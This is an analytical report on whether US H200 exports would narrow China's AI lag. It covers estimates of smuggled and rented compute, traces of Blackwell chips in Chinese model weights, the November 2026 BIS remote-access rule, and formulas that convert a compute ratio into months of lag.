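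ChinaTalk's earlier estimate of smuggled computing power was 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counts about 23 percent more chips but 47 percent more computing power, because it thinks a larger share of the chips were Blackwells, which are more powerful.

ChinaTalk counted chips from every source it could identify and estimated China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly 2 million that Epoch AI's median implies. A second ChinaTalk analysis based its estimate on the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also reached about 2.8 million. The two analysts didn't share their numbers until they had finished, but the second analyst warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

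### Would legal sales displace smuggled chips?

Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a licensed H200 at the reported $27,000 should easily undercut a smuggled one. According to the Financial Times, smugglers sold over $1 billion of chips while the United States blocked H20 sales, and demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when it lifted the block.

By 2025 the most commonly smuggled chip was the B200, a Blackwell chip with 2.3 times the H200's 8-bit speed. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips into China that year, about half of them Blackwells. The rest were mostly Hopper chips, which licensed H200s could replace directly. If they replaced all of those, they would displace about 140,000 H200-equivalents, or 16 percent of the volume that the American cap allows. Even if they somehow displaced every smuggled chip, including the Blackwells,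 they would replace 480,000 H200-equivalents, and sales at the cap would still add 410,000.

This comparison sets one year of smuggling against a cap that China could take several years to use up. If sales at the cap were spread over two or three years, they might do no more than replace smuggled compute, provided that buyers gave up smuggled Blackwells for H200s. Developers who want the fastest chips would have little reason to switch. Enforcement might reduce smuggling more than competition from legal sales would, since the authorities have recently disrupted several large smuggling operations.

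### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

Evidence published in November 2026 suggests that some leading Chinese developers already had Blackwell chips. Mahadik (2026) reports in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that the nonprofit Unemployment Labs found numerical traces of the chips in six models: DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax's M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. All six have open weights, so anyone can download them.

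Before training, a developer's software fills the model with random numbers. The software divides this work among the chip's processor cores, so the arrangement of the numbers depends on the number of cores. Hopper chips have 132, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training barely changes some of these numbers, so they remain in the finished model. The researchers searched for the combination of core count and seed (the random generator's starting value) that would reproduce them.

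Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that the researchers tried about 6 trillion combinations, then ran the process on a real B300. In the closest match, the B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 445 of them exactly. An H100 could not reproduce them. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026) reports that the method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models tested whose developers had disclosed it.

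A match shows which chip generated the starting numbers. The developer could have done the rest of the training on other chips, although that would be odd if it had plenty of Blackwells. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* therefore goes further than the evidence. The findings also don't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that the researchers ruled out specially configured AMD chips for V4-Flash but consider them only very unlikely for the other five models.

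Outside checks are limited so far. Soha reports that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified the results. The public code came with data for only five sets of weights, leaving out V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro, and no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The study also estimates that Kimi K3 and V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months, but with low confidence, because the weights don't reveal how many chips a developer used.

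American officials had made similar claims without publishing technical evidence. In July 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with GB300s and using more of them in Thailand. McGuire, quoted in Citizen Digital's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, argued that companies willing to violate export controls would not respect conditions on licensed chips either. His concern is fair for smuggled chips, but it doesn't apply to chips a company rented legally.

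The newest models tested from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun showed traces only of Hopper chips, but those companies may still have had access to Blackwells. Tencent, for example, had arranged to rent 15,000 of them in Japan.

### How much compute do Chinese companies rent abroad?

Carnegie Endowment (2026) described several deals as legal under the rules then in force, including one by Tencent worth $1.2 billion and covering 15,000 B200s. Those chips have the 8-bit speed of about 34,000 H200s. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years. ByteDance planned to use 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Financial Express. If those are B200s, they match about 82,000 H200s in 8-bit speed.

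American licences reportedly limit each Chinese customer to 75,000 H200s. King (2026) points out in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that cloud rentals had no such limit and included better chips.

King estimates that Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. To get the upper figure, she starts with the 20 million that American chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025:

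- Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out compute leaves about 16 million.
- Removing chips that cloud companies set aside for leading American AI developers leaves about 11 million.
- Sorting out a group of buyers that the sales data don't name leaves about 9 million.

That figure covers the whole rental market, which customers around the world share, so it is very weak evidence about China. The 670,000 estimate comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it. She also cites a ChinaTalk simulation that gave about 1 million. Both estimates could be too low if many deals go unreported, or too high if companies announce capacity that they never install.

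King says rentals could be raising China's compute by over 60 percent, or by at least 80 percent if the ChinaTalk figure is right. These percentages imply China has about 1.1 million to 1.25 million H100-equivalents at home. That is close to Epoch AI's count of legal imports and domestic production, so King seems to have left out smuggled chips. Including them brings the total to about 2 million, and rentals would then add 33 to 50 percent.

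Rentals may also explain why ChinaTalk's total is higher than Epoch AI's. Adding the 670,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents rented abroad to the 2 million in China gives 2.7 million to 3.0 million, a range that includes ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million. An estimate based on the compute Chinese companies need for their models would include chips they use abroad.

The rented share of China's AI compute was likely to grow. In an October 2026 study, IFP estimated that remote access could provide about a third of that compute by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

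Licensed H200s would have replaced little of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. A company with a five-year contract for Blackwells can't easily cancel it, and would have little reason to prefer a slower chip. H200s in China would have some advantages, though, such as keeping data in the country and being harder for Washington to cut off.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS had left it unclear whether its export rules covered chip rentals. Its October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule didn't expressly cover a foreign data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time to such an entity. BIS had also advised that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service.

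BIS filed the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a foreign data centre that will give companies from China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes access to more than 12 million TPP in total.

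The threshold is about 760 H200s or 200 B300s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s are far above it. Operators can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites, because BIS adds up the compute at linked data centres (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

The rule also covers chips already installed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that data centres already providing "significant" compute to these companies must get a licence within 90 days, or by mid-February 2027. American-owned data centres abroad are not exempt. Operators may still serve systems that only rank or recommend products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Separately, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the recipient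 has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

It is uncertain how much the rule will reduce chip rentals by Chinese companies, since BIS could grant many of the licences. The controls cover exports and transfers abroad, so they don't seem to stop Chinese companies from renting chips inside the United States. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for all of the rule, because BIS previously supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, and Congress never passed that bill. BIS argues that some rentals were already illegal, for example when a Chinese company used over half of a data centre's compute.

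Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba said it might affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. Companies have reasons to exaggerate or play down such effects to investors, but Lau's comment suggests that Tencent could not quickly replace the rented chips with domestic ones.

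If the rule ended all the rentals, China would lose access to perhaps 670,000 to 1 million H200-equivalents, about as many as the US cap on H200 exports allows. Licensed H200s could then replace much of the lost compute, but all of their computing power would still be a gain compared with refusing the sales. This is hypothetical for now, because Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by the time the rule took effect.

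### What would the sales cost American buyers?

IFP found that each new H200 made for China delays 1.7 times as much compute as China gains, assuming that memory makers can't produce more. Making 100,000 H200s for China would then delay 75,000 B200s, which together match the 8-bit speed of about 171,000 H200s.

IFP describes the whole loss as American, but it estimates that about 75 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States. If the delays are distributed in the same proportion, the United States loses about 128,000 H200-equivalents, or 1.3 times China's gain, and customers in other countries lose the rest.

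The United States had about 12.9 million H200-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, so losing 128,000 would reduce its total by 1 percent. Adding 100,000 to China's 2 million would increase China's total by 5 percent. Most of the change in America's proportional lead would therefore come from China's gain, even when American buyers lose more compute than China adds.

The ratio of 1.7 depends on which chip the H200 displaces. IFP puts it at nearly 2 for AMD's MI355X and Amazon's Trainium3, and almost 2.6 for Microsoft's Maia 200. It would be lower for the B300, whose eight memory stacks have 12 layers each instead of 8. If the shortage is of the layers themselves, one H200 (48 layers) displaces half a B300 (96 layers), and the ratio is only 1.1 to 1.3.

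IFP says new H200s take capacity from American buyers only if the H200 shares an input with the chips those buyers want, the input is scarce, and those buyers would otherwise get it. All three conditions probably held in 2026. Micron, one of the three main memory makers, could meet only 50 to 66 percent of its customers' demand. When Nvidia paused H200 production in March, it reportedly moved the capacity to its next-generation Rubin chips, which were in strong demand in America. The roughly 250,000 H200s Nvidia had made for China by then may have delayed up to 187,500 B200s.

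The assumption doesn't fit the roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia had in stock, because Nvidia had already used the memory to make them. IFP's evidence that American buyers wanted those chips was weak, but the median price of renting an H200 did rise from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later.

Even for new chips, the loss could be smaller than IFP's maximum. Amkor, an American packaging company, reportedly handles most of the final assembly of H200s for China, which reduces some of the demand on TSMC. If Nvidia buys extra manufacturing capacity at TSMC, it might displace Apple, which would mean fewer iPhones rather than fewer AI chips. Supply should also become more flexible over time. Samsung planned to expand its high-bandwidth memory capacity by nearly 50 percent by the end of 2026, though mostly for a newer type than the H200 uses. SK Hynix and Micron don't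 expect mass production at their new plants before 2027.

When a Chinese company rents a B200 in Malaysia, other customers lose exactly as much compute as the company gains. Because memory is so scarce, other customers would lose 1.7 times as much if China got the same amount of compute from newly made H200s.

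## How is added compute converted into months of progress?

Exports at the American cap of 890,000 H200-equivalents would shorten China's lag behind the United States by roughly 1 to 4 months if the added compute is compared with all the compute China had at the end of 2025. If it is compared with a single year of Chinese chip production, the reduction seems to be 5 to 13 months. The lower estimate is more believable, because the assumptions behind the higher one imply that Chinese models should be much further behind than they are.

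### Deriving the formulas

A lag in months is how long ago the leading models were as capable as the follower's best model is now. One can calculate this lag from compute by assuming that capability depends only on effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling efficiency then has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and the leader's compute grows by a constant factor each year. Let g be the natural logarithm of that factor, so g = ln 5 ≈ 1.61 if compute grows fivefold. Let L be the follower's lag in years.

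The follower's algorithms may be as out of date as its models. In that case it uses the algorithms the leader used L years ago, and it matches the leader of that time if it also has the compute the leader had then. The leader's compute has since grown by a factor of e^(gL), which must equal R. This is the delayed-algorithms formula:

L = ln R ÷ g

Alternatively, both sides may have the same algorithms today. The follower then has better algorithms than the leader had L years ago, so it can match the leader of that time with less compute. Let a be the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement in efficiency. The leader's effective compute has grown by a factor of e^((g + a)L), and this must equal R. This is the shared-algorithms formula:

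L = ln R ÷ (g + a)

Chip sales that multiply China's compute by k reduce the ratio from R to R ÷ k. Since ln(R ÷ k) = ln R − ln k, the sales shorten the lag by ln k ÷ g if algorithms are delayed and by ln k ÷ (g + a) if they are shared.

Doubling China's compute saves the same number of months whether China is 3 times or 30 times behind, because the size of the compute gap cancels out of the calculation. If leading compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles every 5.2 months, so doubling China's compute saves 5.2 months in the delayed-algorithms case. If leading compute grows faster, a given shipment is worth fewer months, but each month contains more progress.

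Algorithmic innovations probably do spread between companies, but with a delay. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists several ways ideas spread, including gossip, researchers changing jobs, and reconstruction from public information. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But a company that learns of an innovation still has to work out the details and then train a new model, which might take three months. Some innovations also help more at larger scale, so the side with more compute gains more from them.

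### How fast do compute and algorithms improve?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 each year, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6.

Total compute has been growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the compute sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. An earlier analysis by Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, estimated that global capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. CNAS uses a historical growth rate of 3 times a year for American compute.

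The 5-times rate fits if capability depends on the size of the largest training runs and both countries devote the same share of their compute to those runs. The 3-times rate fits better if capability depends on all the compute developers have, including what they use for experiments. The largest runs can't outgrow total compute forever, so the slower rate may also be a better guide to the long term.

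For algorithms, the usual estimate is an efficiency gain of about 3 times a year. It comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar figures:

- Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, or 2.8 times a year.
- Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year in 2025.
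- Gundlach and colleagues estimated around 3 times a year from the prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

A much higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks only at models that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any before them. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. This includes gains from post-training (the training that follows pre-training), which Ho and colleagues mostly left out. One commenter on the forum LessWrong thought this was an overestimate but agreed that a factor of 3 was too low.

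Catch-up progress is arguably the right quantity for the shared-algorithms formula, because what matters for a follower is how much compute it needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. But the 16-to-60 range comes from only one analysis of a short period, so the estimates below use a factor of 3 a year unless stated otherwise.

### What would exports at the cap be worth?

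Exports at the cap would add about 45 percent to the roughly 2 million H200-equivalents China had at the end of 2025, so k is 1.45. If algorithms are delayed and leading compute grows fivefold a year, the time saved is ln 1.45 ÷ ln 5 = 0.23 years, or about 3 months.

The alternative is to compare the exports with the 390,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS expected China to make in 2026, which gives k = (390,000 + 890,000) ÷ 390,000 = 3.3. The table also includes Epoch AI's later forecast of 880,000 H200-equivalents from Huawei alone. The results are this report's own calculations, not published estimates.

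| China's compute without the exports | k | Months saved, compute grows 5x a year | Months saved, compute grows 3x a year | Months saved, compute grows 5x and shared algorithms improve 3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total at the end of 2025: 2 million | 1.45 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| CNAS's forecast of 2026 production: 390,000 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2026: 880,000 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 3.1 |

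The choice of baseline affects the estimate more than either growth rate does. Using Epoch AI's full range of 4 to 6 times for training compute growth changes the estimate from 2.7 months to between 2.5 and 3.2. Using CNAS's production forecast as the baseline instead of China's total compute more than triples the 2.7-month estimate.

One year's production leaves out the chips China already has and those it adds that year by other means. Including the smuggled Blackwells that IFP assumed for 2026, equivalent to about 700,000 H200s, reduces k from 3.3 to 1.8 and the saving from 8.9 months to about 4.5.

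Total compute is also an imperfect baseline, because it counts chips like the H20 in full even though they are poor for training. The 1.45 figure might understate the gain for a developer that could put many H200s into one new training cluster.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Benchmark scores measure the lag directly. Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on a single scale. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by 7 months on average, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

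The lag depends heavily on when companies release models. Alibaba's Qwen3 thinking model of July 2025 scored 145.3 on the index, between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of March (144.0) and OpenAI's o3 of April (146.8), so Alibaba was three to four months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 in December scored no higher, and by then the lag had grown to about eight months.

The estimated lag also depends on which tests are used. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set of benchmarks, chosen in advance, it performed like GPT-5, released eight months earlier. V4 scored close to the newest OpenAI model on a public set of science questions (90 percent against 96) but far below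 it on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language (44 percent against 78). DeepSeek put the lag at about 3 to 6 months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a somewhat shorter lag of about six months, because GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from December. The lag in cyber capabilities was about four months.

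A week later, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best public American models in tests of front-end coding, and contrasted this with earlier estimates of a 6-to-12-month lag. More general measures don't support the headline. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier, or 6.1 months using trend lines fitted to each country's best models. An index from the testing company Artificial Analysis gave a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, but 58 percent of its weight is on agent tasks and short coding problems. In *On Kimi K3*, another newsletter writer, thezvi, estimated a lag of at least four months, with a median guess of six.

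The lag seemed to shorten in 2026. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed American ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

If progress speeds up, the lag in months can shrink even when the difference in capability doesn't. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026 were four months behind the leading models on average, but that the gap in scores was 8 points. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gain would take about seven months, so the leading models had presumably improved faster than usual in those four months.

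These lags and the results of the formulas are all backward-looking. scaling01 also estimates a forward-looking lag, the time China will need to reach the current American level. On this estimate, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 in March 2027, 11 months later. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone give just under nine months. The forward-looking lag is longer than the backward-looking one because the American trend is steeper.

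The difference also changes the estimated effect of chip sales, because the date China reaches a fixed level depends on how fast China's own compute grows, not America's. If Chinese compute tripled each year and shared algorithms improved threefold each year, exports at the cap would bring that date forward by 2.0 months instead of 1.6.

### Do the formulas predict the right lag?

The United States had roughly 10 times as much compute as China, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). With leading compute growing fivefold a year, that ratio gives a lag of ln 10 ÷ ln 5 = 1.43 years, or 17 months, if China gets new algorithms late, and 10 months if both countries have the same algorithms. The measured average is about 7 months, so both formulas overestimate the lag.

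One possible reason is that a ratio of 10 is too high. The chart in RAND's own commentary shows the United States with 77 percent of the world's compute and China with 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4. The estimates for the end of 2025 (12.9 million H200-equivalents against 2 million) give almost the same ratio. Using 6.4 reduces the predicted lags to 14 and 8 months.

Chinese companies may also rent the equivalent of 670,000 to 1 million H200s abroad, which would lower the ratio further, to between 4.3 and 4.8. With shared algorithms, the predicted lag would then be 6.5 to 7 months, almost exactly what Epoch AI measured. The rental estimate is too uncertain for this close match to mean much.

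The other likely reason is that catching up is easier than the 3-times rate implies. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, the low end of MIRI's range, a ratio of 10 predicts a lag of 6.3 months. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese laboratories probably stay close through more efficient models, smuggled chips, overseas compute and learning from American models. The measured lag can't show how much each contributes.

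Kimi K3 started an argument about whether compute matters much. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind, who argued that a small laboratory with good judgment can greatly reduce the compute a frontier model needs. Moonshot, which developed K3, has only about 300 employees, and a week earlier SemiAnalysis had said Chinese laboratories had too little compute to reach the frontier. SemiAnalysis' founder, Dylan Patel, agreed that talent had made up for much of the shortage, but noted that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. K3 is the largest open-weight model so far, at 2.8 trillion parameters, and its preliminary score was right on the existing trend line for Chinese models. K3 therefore supports the claim that Moonshot found more compute better than it supports the claim that compute no longer matters.

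There is a way to estimate the value of the exports without choosing either growth rate. If the lag is proportional to ln R, then the time saved is the measured lag multiplied by ln k ÷ ln R. For a 7-month lag and the comparison with China's total compute:

- With a ratio of 10: 7 × 0.37 ÷ 2.30 = 1.1 months
- With a ratio of 6.5: 7 × 0.37 ÷ 1.87 = 1.4 months

Adding rented chips to China's total lowers both k and R, and the result stays close to 1.3 months. This estimate is lower than the 1.6 to 4 months in the table because it accounts for Chinese developers having done better than their compute would suggest.

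The comparison with yearly production does worse on this test. IFP expected the United States to add 13.1 million H200-equivalents in 2026, 34 times CNAS's forecast for China. That ratio would put Chinese models 26 months behind with delayed algorithms and 16 months with shared ones. The real lag was less than half the lower figure, so the savings of 5 to 13 months are probably much too high.

### What do the formulas leave out?

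The formulas treat each country as a single developer, so they can miss the effect of sales concentrated in one laboratory. Suppose a Chinese laboratory with the equivalent of 50,000 H200s bought 75,000 more, the reported limit for each customer under the American licences. Its compute would rise 2.5 times, and it would gain about 7 months with delayed algorithms or about 4 with shared ones. If its models were already China's best, China's lag would shrink by that much, even though the country's total compute would rise by less than 4 percent.

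A country can also concentrate the compute it already has. RAND compares compute to factory equipment because a country with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about 4.2 × 10^24 operations. Running at a third of their rated 8-bit speed, 75,000 H200s could perform about 90 times that number in three months.

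A shortage of chips for the final training run probably isn't the main constraint on Chinese developers. Epoch AI finds that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Extra H200s would let them test more ideas, but it's hard to say how many months of progress that would add.

The size of the final training run is also a weak guide to how good an individual model will be. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI used almost 8 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher.

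Chips used to serve customers don't improve the next model. If Chinese companies used the H200s for the same mix of work as their other chips, k would still be 1.45. If they used all the H200s to serve customers and moved no other chips to research, the lag would not change. At the other extreme, suppose half of China's 2 million H200-equivalents were serving customers and every new H200 went to research and training. Compute for development would rise 1.89 times, which converts to 4.7 months of progress with delayed algorithms and 2.8 with shared ones.

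RAND argues that using compute to run models matters more than the lag. In its view, a country's economic gain from AI depends on how many copies of its models it can run, and therefore on its total compute. H200s could let Chinese companies serve many more customers even if they didn't reduce China's lag.

In distillation, a developer trains its model on large amounts of text generated by a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI's patchy evidence suggests that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold. Developers transferred much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models using only about 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

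Epoch AI doubts that distillation is enough to make up for a tenfold compute gap. If distillation divides the gap by 3, from 10 to 3.3, the predicted lag falls to 9 months with delayed algorithms and 5 months with shared ones. The measured lag of 7 months is midway between these predictions.

The effect of distillation on the value of extra chips is less obvious. If distillation cuts the compute a developer needs by a fixed factor, the factor cancels out and the exports save as many months as before. If it instead keeps reducing the compute needed to copy old capabilities each month, it raises a, and the exports save less time. If a is 16 times a year, the saving falls from 1.6 months to 1.0. American companies could also keep their best models private or block suspicious accounts, which would make Chinese developers depend more on their own compute.

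Chips provide no compute until their owner has the space and power to run them, and training a new model then takes months. Meanwhile, China's other compute grows, so a one-time addition of chips makes up a smaller share of the total. Under the table's assumptions, China's other compute doubles every year and leading compute grows fivefold.

| Time after the end of 2025 | China's other compute (H200-equivalents) | k | Months saved, delayed algorithms | Months saved, shared algorithms |
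|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 million | 1.45 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| One year | 4 million | 1.22 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Two years | 8 million | 1.11 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

China would therefore lose almost half of the benefit if it got the chips running a year late. The benefit would not fade in this way if sales continued and grew every year.

The benefit could also last longer than the table suggests if developers used the chips to speed up their research. Epoch AI expects AI models to become much more useful for AI research within a few years, and companies with more compute can run more of them. It sees this mainly as a reason for the American lead to grow even if the compute ratio stays the same. But Chinese developers would also gain more from extra compute, because any better algorithms they found would still be useful after the H200s were obsolete.

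## What gains and losses of lead have been claimed, and do they follow?

No think tank, forecaster or government body seems to have published an estimate of the effect of H20 or H200 sales alone in months of AI progress. Most estimates in months concern American compute, export controls or AI regulation as a whole. Claims about the chips themselves use other units. The Institute for Progress (IFP) gives ratios of new compute, and McGuire's "two-to-three-year boost" refers to compute China can acquire. City Journal's *Trump’s Misguided Chips Deal With China* warned that 1.3 million H20s would be the largest single block of inference hardware in China.

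The broader claims can still be checked against the compute figures, and several of them imply a value for H200 sales.

### Ten times the compute, one to two years ahead

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander equates a tenfold American compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, or half to one model generation. He doesn't explain how he got this range. It fits the 17 months that the delayed-algorithms formula gives for a tenfold ratio. But he also writes that each country quickly picks up or steals most of the other's advances, which is closer to the shared-algorithms case, where the lead would be 10 months. The measured average lead of seven months is also below his range.

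Alexander, who supports AI safety regulation, argues mainly that it would shorten the American lead far less than chip exports would. He estimates that the regulation under discussion would add 1 to 2 percent to training costs, reducing a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8 times. With delayed algorithms, that would shorten the lead by about five days. For exports, he uses IFP's model of B30A sales, in which the advantage falls from between 10 and 30 times to about 2 times. This exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because IFP's ratios cover one year's new chips while his tenfold ratio covers total compute. Exports of H200s at the American cap would multiply China's total compute by about 1.45. By his equation, that would shorten the lead by 2 to 4 months, still far more than the five days from regulation.

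IFP has made the most useful conversion of compute into months of lead, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad, and IFP expects this to produce an American lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months. The shared-algorithms formula gives a similar 12.3 months for the same ratio. At 3.25 months per doubling, exports at the cap would shorten the American lead by about 1.7 months.

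80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* treats the ratio of 16 as the ratio between the two countries, but it is a ratio between laboratories. The ratio between the countries was only about 6.5 at the end of 2025, which would imply a lag of about 9 months instead of 13.

### Does compute explain the seven-month lag?

Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months for Chinese models, which the researcher Erich Grunewald attributes mainly to compute. This is plausible, since almost every estimate of the compute ratio predicts a lag of at least seven months, but it is harder to explain why Chinese models aren't further behind.

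IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours likens this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This is the same estimate expressed in chips, because four times as many would cut the ratio from 16 to 4, a difference of two doublings, or 6.5 months. In Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

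The evidence for these estimates is thin. IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the benefits of distillation vary a lot between capabilities. They are largest where a laboratory has no full training setup of its own. If the national ratio of 6.5 is the right one, distillation has to explain only about two months. ChinaTalk estimates that the true lag is about two months longer than Epoch AI's figure, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. That would leave even less for distillation to explain.

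Talent is another possible cause of the lag, but it is hard to separate from compute. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Qian also says the compute shortage makes recruitment harder, because researchers have less freedom to try new ideas.

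Chinese companies mostly blame a shortage of compute too. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), leading Chinese laboratories call it a chief constraint on their progress and attribute it to export controls. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. A former ByteDance researcher cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said shortages of chips and good training data had led some laboratories to distil Anthropic's Claude models "just to be fast".

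These companies want to buy chips, and a shortage also gives them an excuse for a late or disappointing model. But they had reportedly ordered over 2 million H200s by January 2026, which suggests that their complaints of a shortage are sincere. Chinese officials have the opposite incentive, and Anthropic writes that the people in China who call the controls futile seem to be mainly officials and state media. Some laboratory heads are also more confident. When Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Tang Jie of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long".

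### AI Futures: a fivefold advantage and a short lead

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that compute decides the race but expects only a small American lead. *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent. That fivefold ratio would normally put China 7 to 12 months behind. The group's scenario has China only three to six months behind through 2028, because it assumes that what matters is the compute in a single project.

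In the scenario, China puts two-thirds of its compute into one national project, which then has 10 percent of the world's total. The leading American company has 15 to 20 percent, or 1.5 to 2 times as much. With delayed algorithms, that ratio gives a lag of 3.0 to 5.2 months, so the forecast is consistent with its assumptions.

In the scenario, China starts to pool its compute in 2026. But late that year Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance still had separate stockpiles, and the smaller laboratories were competing for what they could get. Chinese models stayed about six months behind anyway, so the forecast was roughly right about the lag, but pooling probably wasn't the reason.

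If China did pool its compute, H200 sales would matter more. If exports reached the cap, a project that received its share of them would gain about 2.7 months, at least half of a lead of 3.0 to 5.2 months.

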